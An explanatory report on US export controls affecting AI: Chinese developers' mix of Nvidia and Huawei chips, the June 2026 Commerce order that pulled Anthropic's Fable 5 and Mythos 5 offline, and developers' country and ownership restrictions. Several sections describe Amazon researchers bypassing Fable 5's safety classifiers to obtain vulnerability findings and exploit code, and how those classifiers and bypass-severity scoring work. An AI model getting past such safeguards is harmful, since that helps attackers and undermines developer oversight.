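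At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said it would release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, three quarters early and described a design for linking a million processors. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that the company also admitted supply could not keep up with demand. An earlier release will not help developers much if Huawei can't make enough chips.

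### DeepSeek's move between Nvidia and Huawei

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed accounts of its hardware. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips to stay under the 2022 limit. BIS restricted H800 sales to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek kept the chips it had. In early 2025 it was also using H800s to serve V3 and its reasoning model, R1. Over one day that February, it used an average of about 1,800 to serve the models. At night, when demand was lower, it moved some of them to research and training.

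DeepSeek then tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it could not complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascends for serving. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips. Representative John Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House committee on competition with China, cited that report in a letter opposing the H200 sales. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence for the most serious allegation, that smugglers had dismantled foreign data centres to supply DeepSeek.

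Serving models is easier to move to Huawei chips than training them, because serving needs only part of the software and a faulty chip spoils a few answers instead of stopping thousands of other chips. But engineers still have to port the code from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's equivalent, CANN.

An unsupported number format can also increase the number of chips a model needs. DeepSeek released V3 in an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C does not support. The model has 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits each its weights take up 671 gigabytes and would fit on six 910Cs, which have 128 gigabytes of memory apiece. Converting the weights to a 16-bit format doubles their size, so they need eleven chips, not counting the memory needed for users' requests.

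Huawei's engineers found a more efficient method for R1, which is the same size. They converted the model to 8-bit integers, which the 910C does support, and reported in June 2025 that it was about as accurate as before. The conversion takes care because integers are evenly spaced, while floating-point numbers are packed more closely near zero, where most weights lie. In August 2025 DeepSeek said it had chosen V3.1's number format with the next generation of Chinese chips in mind. That should reduce the need for such conversions.

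Training a large model on Ascends is possible. Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of them, at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. But Huawei knows its own chips and software better than any customer. It wants Ascends to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). That would spare other developers much of the work of getting their models to run on the chips.

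### Which chips do which work

Large Chinese developers now combine several kinds of computing, roughly as follows.

| Computing | Main use | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Training large models, serving foreign users | US licence above 12 million TPP at one data centre |
| Licensed H200s | Training in China | Beijing's approval; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Older Nvidia chips already in China | Training and serving | Little new supply |
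| Chinese chips | Mostly serving, some training | Memory, production and software |
| RTX Pro 5500 cards | Probably serving | Slow links between cards |

Smaller developers may have access to only one or two of these. For the largest developers, rented chips still matter more than licensed ones. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, ByteDance's 10,000 H200s would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, while the 36,000 B200s it planned to rent in Malaysia would take about one month. Alibaba's full allocation of 75,000 H200s would take less than six weeks, so licensed imports could replace a good deal of foreign renting if both governments allowed them.

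Export controls are the main reason for this mix of chips and locations. Without them, Alibaba and ByteDance would probably still use some of their own chips to save money, as Google and Amazon do, but they would have little reason to train partly in Malaysia and partly on whatever Nvidia chips they can get in China. Beijing's guidance now gives them a second reason to use several kinds of chip.

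### Have the controls slowed Chinese models?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Moonshot's model in the summer of 2026 came close to the best American ones. These comparisons cover only released models, so they are weak evidence of what either side has in its laboratories.

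The gap in computing power is much larger. McGuire, who supports strict controls, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The figure leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese makers, but even several times as much would be a small share of Nvidia's output.

Chinese developers have blamed a lack of computing power for trailing American rivals. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading American models because it had used less computation in training. Lin Junyang, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing to research while his own team used most of its computing to serve customers. Developers have an interest in explaining why they are behind, but DeepSeek's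 explanation fits the numbers, and Lin was admitting a weakness to competitors.

Lin's complaint suggests that the controls do more harm to experiments than to any single training run. A developer can usually gather enough chips for one big run by making other projects wait. That leaves fewer chips for testing ideas for the next model, and every new user makes the shortage worse. Publishing a model's weights eases the shortage somewhat, because other companies can serve the model on their own chips.

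The chip shortage has, however, pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million H800-hours to train V3, which would have cost about $5.6 million to rent, not counting earlier experiments. This was very cheap for a model of its quality at the time. But DeepSeek published its methods, and American developers can apply them to far more chips, so efficiency helps Chinese developers stay close but not necessarily catch up. Some of their progress may also have come from copying the outputs of American models.

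Some argue that the controls help Chinese chip makers in the longer term by removing their strongest competitor. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers in China. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take 90% of the market. These figures show that Nvidia is losing market share, but not that China has enough chips, because Huawei could have 90% of the market even during a shortage if nobody else were allowed to sell there.

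The controls only partly explain the protected market. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign companies as its own became more capable. China's refusal of H200 chips that the United States had approved is good evidence for this. The controls give Huawei customers by keeping out Nvidia's best chips, but they also make those customers harder to supply, because they deny Huawei foreign memory, factories and manufacturing equipment.

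Supporters of selling H200s hoped Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology. Opponents feared the chips would do more for Chinese AI than for Nvidia. At a House hearing in January, Mast said that with free access to Nvidia's chips China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but warned more American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes.

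Beijing's guidance weakens the case for the sales. If Chinese companies may use H200s only for training, and only in small numbers, the sales will not keep Huawei out of the serving market, where it most needs customers. The opponents' fears have not come true, because so few chips have arrived.

The controls have probably set Chinese developers back by some months, mainly by leaving them less computing power for experiments and for serving users. Since mid-2026, however, the Chinese government has caused part of the shortage, accepting slower progress in the hope of building a stronger chip industry. If Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, Chinese developers will go without the American chips while Huawei still has too few of its own to sell them.

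## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first known use of US export controls against named AI models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from every customer, including Americans. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. While chip controls limit where a developer can compute, this order stopped Anthropic from selling a finished model, even from data centres in the United States.

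### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

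Anthropic received the order three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to its statement that evening, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order was an "is informed" letter, the tool the government had used to restrict Nvidia's chips in 2022. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which took effect immediately. It also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report described in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

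The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the shutdown by having his computer send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last answer came just before 9:58 pm Washington time, and a minute later he got an error message that recommended an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had taken about four and a half hours to withdraw a model that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

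On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Reddie (2026), he had decided that there were enough safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
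|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | First letter | None | None |
| 26 June | Second letter | None | More than 100 listed US institutions |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | None until the next day | Listed US institutions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public | Listed US institutions, with talks on adding others |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, probably because the government could list its users by name, which nobody could do for Fable 5.

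The US government kept a role after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. A foreign bank waiting for Mythos 5 in July faced no published export restriction, but its access still depended on talks between Anthropic and the government.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. The EAR do not count US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign, so a German with a green card could legally have used Fable 5, but a German colleague on a work visa could not.

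Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online company typically knows a user's email address, payment card and approximate location. It could use the location to block most people outside the United States, but not to tell whether someone in Ohio is a citizen. The company knows even less about people who reach a model through another business. If a bank builds Claude into its own software, Anthropic sees requests from the bank's account but not the nationality of the employee typing them.

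Checking users' passports would have taken far longer than one evening, and even a very accurate check would have left a legal risk. If 50 million foreign nationals had tried to use Fable 5 and a check had caught 99.9% of them, 50,000 would still have got through. Because violations could lead to criminal charges, Anthropic had a strong reason to turn the models off before working out which users it could serve.

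The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. BIS had left such deemed exports out of its 2022 chip controls, but Anthropic now needed a licence before a foreign engineer in San Francisco could work on its newest model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor, warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

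In his second letter, Lutnick mostly dropped nationality as a criterion for access. He exempted the listed organisations and all their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from the letter's text that the exemptions applied only to Mythos 5. Read literally, the letter allowed an Indian engineer at Anthropic to work on Mythos 5 between 26 and 30 June, but not on Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

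### What Amazon's researchers had found

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Defenders routinely do this kind of work to repair their systems, but attackers can use the same results to break in.

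The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the letter contained no details of the government's concern.

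Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the code that demonstrated an attack, and all of them could. If a Chinese model could already do this, restricting Fable 5 would not have kept that particular ability from China.

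These results are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not found a new danger, although Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted it back on sale. They are weaker evidence about what a better technique might find. Fable 5's safeguards restrict access to the same abilities that Mythos 5 has, so an official could worry less about these vulnerabilities than about somebody having bypassed the safeguards.

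Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests as well, as a margin of safety, so that a minor bypass reaches only tasks inside that margin. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass did no more than this. The company expected narrow failures and was more concerned about a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of attacks. No tester had found a universal bypass by the end of June.

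Outsiders can't fully settle the dispute, because the government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is fair, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide restriction, though CAISI may have tested different things from the ones that alarmed Lutnick.

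To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the product slightly less useful to customers when they regained access.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It will report serious bypasses and misuse quickly, and provide computing power for government research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a bypass is, using four criteria:

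- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

According to Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale might have helped the two sides argue more precisely in June, but officials would still have had to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

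### One model on three clouds

Anthropic sold Fable 5 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The order applied to the model wherever it ran, so a customer that had signed up with both Amazon and Google to avoid interruptions lost Fable 5 on both.

Using different chips did not help either. Anthropic still had its Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia chips, and could lawfully use them to run Opus 4.8 and for plenty of other work, but it could not run its best product on them for customers.

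Moving the work to another country would not have helped, because Lutnick's order also covered sending the model abroad. Anthropic also could not serve foreign users from American data centres, the usual way to avoid an export licence, because the order restricted foreign access itself.

Selling Fable 5 through several clouds may even have slightly slowed its return, because someone has to switch the model off and on again in each sales channel. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on the three outside clouds "as quickly as possible".

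Amazon was in an unusual position because it was one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, sold Fable 5 to its own customers, and employed the researchers who found the problem. The shutdown cost it sales, which suggests that it took the finding seriously. But Amazon also invests in OpenAI, so its interests were mixed. A developer that depends on a large cloud company should expect that company to test the models it hosts and perhaps report its findings to the government.

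To guard against this kind of order, a customer needs a different model, preferably from a different developer. A model with published weights offers more protection, because nobody can remotely withdraw a copy the customer has downloaded. That is one reason some foreign governments want models they control.

### What customers had to check

The order created work for companies that had never considered themselves exporters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to find every route by which their staff or systems could reach the models. Under that advice, a Boston software company with 300 programmers, 40 of them on work visas, and a support team in Toronto would check how each of those employees, and each of its systems, could reach them.

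Its lawyers would probably start with the programmers' coding assistant, which uses Claude openly. Indirect uses are harder to find. The Toronto team may use a customer-service program whose supplier sends difficult questions to Fable 5 without saying so. An automated agent may review code overnight. Another program may always select Anthropic's newest model, in which case it would have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone in Boston choosing it. The company has to search its software for both models' names and any aliases, check which model each program falls back on, and ask its suppliers which models their products use or fall back on.

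Next, the company has to work out who can use each of these tools. The Toronto staff are easy to identify, but the 40 programmers on visas are spread across teams, and contractors may not be in the company's personnel records. An aerospace manufacturer probably has this information already because it handles controlled designs, but a typical software company has to collect it without breaking employment discrimination laws.

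A fallback also needs preparation. The error message pointed users to Opus 4.8, but the Boston company may have promised a hospital that it would test any new model before using it on the hospital's data. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses, and another developer might keep data for a longer or shorter time. It makes sense to test fallbacks in advance and to include at least one model from another developer, because a second letter could cover Opus as well.

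Finally, Greenberg Traurig recommended keeping records of when access stopped and what replaced the model. If an official later asks whether a Canadian employee used Fable 5 on 13 June, the company can answer much better from a dated log than from a manager's memory.

In June most customers needed these checks to find out which of their systems had stopped working. They didn't need them to stay within the law, since Anthropic had already cut off everyone. After 26 June the 100 or so listed institutions had a harder job, because the passage Axios quoted exempts their foreign employees but doesn't mention contractors or foreign subsidiaries. Before logging in, a listed power company that outsources its security work to an Indian firm would have needed to ask whether the exemption covered that firm. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed company still needed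 a fallback.

### Was access to a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries. The second, a section of the 2018 export-control law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

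The first power is an awkward basis for a worldwide order because it concerns military intelligence in a few countries, while the letter also restricted ordinary civilians in countries such as Canada. The government could argue that only a general restriction would work, since intelligence agents can pose as civilians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for the concern, but says that nobody had used these grounds before to require licences for every foreign person in the world.

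The second power fits better, because the law does not limit it to particular countries and lets the government impose a control by informing a single company. But the same section sets up a process for several agencies to identify the technologies that need controls. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. He was comparing it with ordinary licence applications, which other departments review, and a court might not accept that reasoning for a new kind of control.

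Both powers apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. There are three candidates:

| What might count as the export | Argument for | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are a file that someone can copy and use | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | They could contain information needed to build or use controlled items | The order covered all access, including harmless answers |
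| Access to the running model | Users can benefit from its abilities without the weights | BIS had long treated remote use as a service |

The weights are the easiest case. If Anthropic lets a French engineer in San Francisco copy or inspect them, it has probably released technology to a foreign national. This could justify restrictions on some of its staff, but not on its customers.

Rozenshtein suggests the argument that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a detailed plan for a cyberattack might qualify, while a soup recipe would not. To defend a ban that covers both kinds of answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate them, which was the factual point in dispute.

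The most important question for the industry is whether access to a model counts as an export, and BIS's cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 weigh against the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said "theoretical or potential access" to technology was not a release of it. The essay also considers distillation, in which someone trains a new model on millions of another model's answers. Commerce could argue that access therefore gives away the technology bit by bit. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and BIS doesn't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

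Opponents of the order can also ask why BIS needs the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, if BIS already has power over remote access. The point is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to end doubt about whether an agency has it.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, a natural argument to lead with because the 2018 law exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency. The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which gives a judge less reason to decide the case. No court appears to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

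Under the published law, the order was probably valid for model weights but doubtful for ordinary use of the models. That doubt may matter less than it seems, because a legally doubtful order can keep a model offline for weeks before a judge considers it. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, and most companies facing criminal charges would do the same.

### Objections to governing by letter

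Anthropic objected to the process, not to the idea that the government could stop a release. It said that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay earlier that month that the government should have the power to stop releases, provided that there were outside assessments and protection against political favouritism.

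The government had not publicly applied the same standard to everyone, and Rozenshtein wrote that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic was already in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and the quick settlement is some evidence that he did not. But because the letter gave no detailed reasons, Anthropic's competitors could not tell whether to worry about weak safeguards or about quarrels with the administration.

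According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), letters like this normally name particular customers or countries and often come before a public rule. BIS published general criteria about six weeks after the first chip letter, but no public rule has followed the letter to Anthropic. A developer can calculate whether its chips exceed a TPP limit but has no equivalent way to tell whether its next model will need a licence.

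Members of both parties raised versions of this concern. In a letter to Lutnick that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June, House members called the order "a significant new application" of export controls. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised making policy by private letter. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

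The best defence of the letter is that it acted quickly. If Amazon's finding had been as dangerous as Sacks said, waiting months for a public rule would have given attackers time to use it. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and a strong critic, conceded in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the action might have been legitimate and another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. By early December, Congress had three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models but had passed none, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

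An emergency also doesn't explain why the restriction covered every foreign user for eighteen days. Lutnick could have stopped an attacker just as quickly by starting with a short suspension that expired unless he gave Anthropic his reasons in writing.

### OpenAI's release and the unpublished framework

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump thought that would hold back innovation. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the final version as an admission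 that the administration had to do something, "no matter how timid".

The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of designing the tests. Commerce, which had only an advisory role, sent its letter to Anthropic before the testing process existed.

The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In the June letter, Lutnick used export-control powers that the order had not created and did not limit, so the letter does not strictly contradict this clause, though critics think it does. Developers could not rely on the clause as a promise that they would never need permission, as became clear within two weeks.

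OpenAI's next release suggests how the letter affected other developers. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

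There is no public sign that OpenAI received its own letter. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI cooperated because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, and Kessler made a similar point about companies in general in July, saying they now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it was helping to design that process and a twelve-day delay does much less harm than a public fight.

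The administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, says in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret on 13 October. He did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question, which has no public answer, matters most to a British agency that wants to test an American model before release.

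Companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on 29 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House said in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These measures concern how companies check their own work and do not determine which foreigners may use a model.

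The order and the accord offer foreign customers little certainty. The order may delay their access while American partners go first, and no published rule under either document defines when the government may cut them off after a model's general release.

### The power that remains

In November BIS removed classification 4E091, its control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster confirms. The removal does not mean that BIS gave up its power over models, because Lutnick had not used 4E091 in June. BIS had stopped enforcing it a year earlier, and it covered only weights, not access.

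One of the two powers he used comes from an Act of Congress, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot repeal. The other, section 744.22, is a regulation that BIS could have changed in the same document, but neither Morrison Foerster's account nor BIS's summary mentions a change to it. BIS can therefore still send another letter, though the same doubts about whether access is an export would apply.

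With 4E091 removed, developers no longer have to plan for a general licence requirement when they put weights in a foreign data centre. However, a letter could stop them from using a particular model there with immediate effect, and they have to plan for that possibility.

BIS could make the risk more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a temporary category in the EAR for items without a permanent entry. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, and could prepare nationality checks or a list of approved customers. The government would lose some freedom to act case by case, which may be why it has not used the category this way.

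## Which countries and companies US developers refuse to serve

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose not to sell their models in China long before the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026. Export law generally didn't require this, since BIS had treated online use of software as a service rather than an export. Anthropic has announced broader restrictions than the other two, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. It also accuses Chinese developers of getting around its restrictions to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation.

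### Where the three companies sell

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where customers can use its API, the interface other companies use to build on its models. The list leaves out China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela. Google's similar list for its Gemini API includes Venezuela but leaves out Afghanistan and Myanmar, which OpenAI serves. Anthropic also refuses customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

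Sanctions explain part of these lists. The United States has near-total embargoes on Cuba, Iran, North Korea and some Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. The embargoes on those parts of Ukraine are probably why OpenAI lists the country "with certain exceptions". But no embargo stops American companies from selling ordinary chatbot subscriptions in mainland China or Hong Kong.

The lists don't match the chip rules either. OpenAI serves Iraq, Libya and Zimbabwe, which, like China, are D:5 countries. A company in Zimbabwe would need a US licence to buy a rack of H100s, but it can sign up for OpenAI's API with a payment card.

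OpenAI and Google give no reasons alongside their lists. Anthropic gives a broad reason, "legal, regulatory, and security risks", but has explained its position on China in much more detail.

OpenAI's restriction also applies to its customers' customers. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend an account for "offering access" outside the listed countries, as well as for using the service there. A German company that builds a translation app on OpenAI's API therefore risks suspension if it sells the app in Hong Kong, even though Germany is a supported country.

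### Anthropic's ownership rule

Restricting service by country doesn't exclude a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reports that Chinese firms were using such subsidiaries to reach Claude. Anthropic now refuses to serve any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

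Anthropic's ownership test resembles the headquarters rule for chips, but a firm can fall under one and not the other. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a software firm in Singapore. None of them is its parent, so the headquarters rule may not apply, but their combined 60% exceeds Anthropic's 50% limit. However, Anthropic's test counts shares owned by companies and does not mention shares owned by individual Chinese citizens.

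Indirect ownership is harder to calculate. If a Shanghai company owns 80% of a holding company that owns 60% of a firm in Berlin, multiplying the two stakes gives 48%, just under the limit. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the Berlin firm. Anthropic did not specify a method, though its emphasis on control suggests it would refuse the Berlin firm.

One reason Anthropic gave is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their managers want and wherever they operate. It also said that subsidiaries could distil Claude, use it to build products that end up serving the Chinese military, or use it to compete with American and allied technology companies. The concern about competition is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

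Anthropic's rule against selling to majority Chinese-owned companies took effect immediately. It could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. Read literally, the rule also excludes the Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars, because Geely of Hangzhou owns most of its shares. Anthropic announced no exception for such companies. ByteDance's 19.9% stake in TikTok's US business is far short of a majority.

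Daily Tribune (2025) quoted an observer who called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. The Financial Times reported that an Anthropic executive expected the ban to cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That would have been a few per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which a fast-growing company short of computing power could easily afford to lose.

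### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic offers its Claude website only to people physically in a supported region, and it tells customers to make sure their card's billing address matches the country. These checks are inexpensive and stop many ordinary users, but they reveal little about who owns a company.

Ownership is much harder to check automatically. A company's immediate owner may appear in a public register, but that owner's parent may be in a country that keeps such records private. Anthropic's lawyers can ask for documents when negotiating a large contract, but when a small company signs up online, Anthropic probably has to rely on what the customer declares, at least until something looks suspicious.

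Anthropic also monitors accounts after they open. It said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its systems can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of operating from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail this check. It also tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation, because banning them one at a time achieves little.

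Location rules can also help Anthropic act on other risks. In May 2026 it relied on its regional policy to ban accounts that were using Claude to redesign toxins in two state-supported research projects, mostly for stated medical purposes. Its biological safeguards had let most of the work through because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. This suggests that country rules are attractive partly because developers can enforce them without proving what a user intended.

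When a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon holds the account, takes the payment and has the billing details, while Anthropic knows less about the customer. The customer has to satisfy both companies' terms. Anthropic's ownership rule also applies to customers who buy through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic can't enforce that rule well without Amazon's help. Amazon has asked new Claude customers to describe their company and intended use, and Anthropic shares technical signs of abuse with cloud providers.

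### The same model through two channels

A developer's own service and a cloud platform can have different rules about who may use the same model. Google tells people outside its supported countries to try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, which has since been renamed. A start-up in Hong Kong that can't use the developer service may therefore have another lawful way to buy Gemini, though Google doesn't promise to accept it as a cloud customer.

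| Customer | Model | From the developer | Through a cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Paris | Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up in Hong Kong | Gemini | No | Google suggests trying |
| Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur | Claude | Yes | Yes, from Amazon |
| Chinese-owned company in Kuala Lumpur | Claude | No | No |

In 2024, access to OpenAI's models from China depended on which company provided it. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China that July, but its decision did not bind Microsoft, which said that eligible customers in China could still use the models on its Azure cloud, from data centres outside the country. Anthropic's ownership rule was stricter because it also covered access through cloud providers.

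Such differences may arise partly because a cloud company usually knows its business customers better than a developer knows someone who signs up with an email address. The cloud company also has more to lose by refusing them, because a customer that can't get a model may move its databases and other work to a competing cloud.

Where the computing happens can also depend on whether a customer buys Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon. Anthropic's direct customers can allow processing anywhere or restrict it to the United States, according to the company's *Data residency*, so a Malaysian bank can't restrict it to Malaysia. Amazon offers Claude to customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Taiwan but can send each request to another of its regions, according to The AI Report's *Amazon Bedrock Expands Cross-Region Access to Anthropic Claude Models*. This service doesn't guarantee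 local processing either, but the bank may prefer Amazon because it already has a contract and security review there.

### What American developers say Chinese ones took

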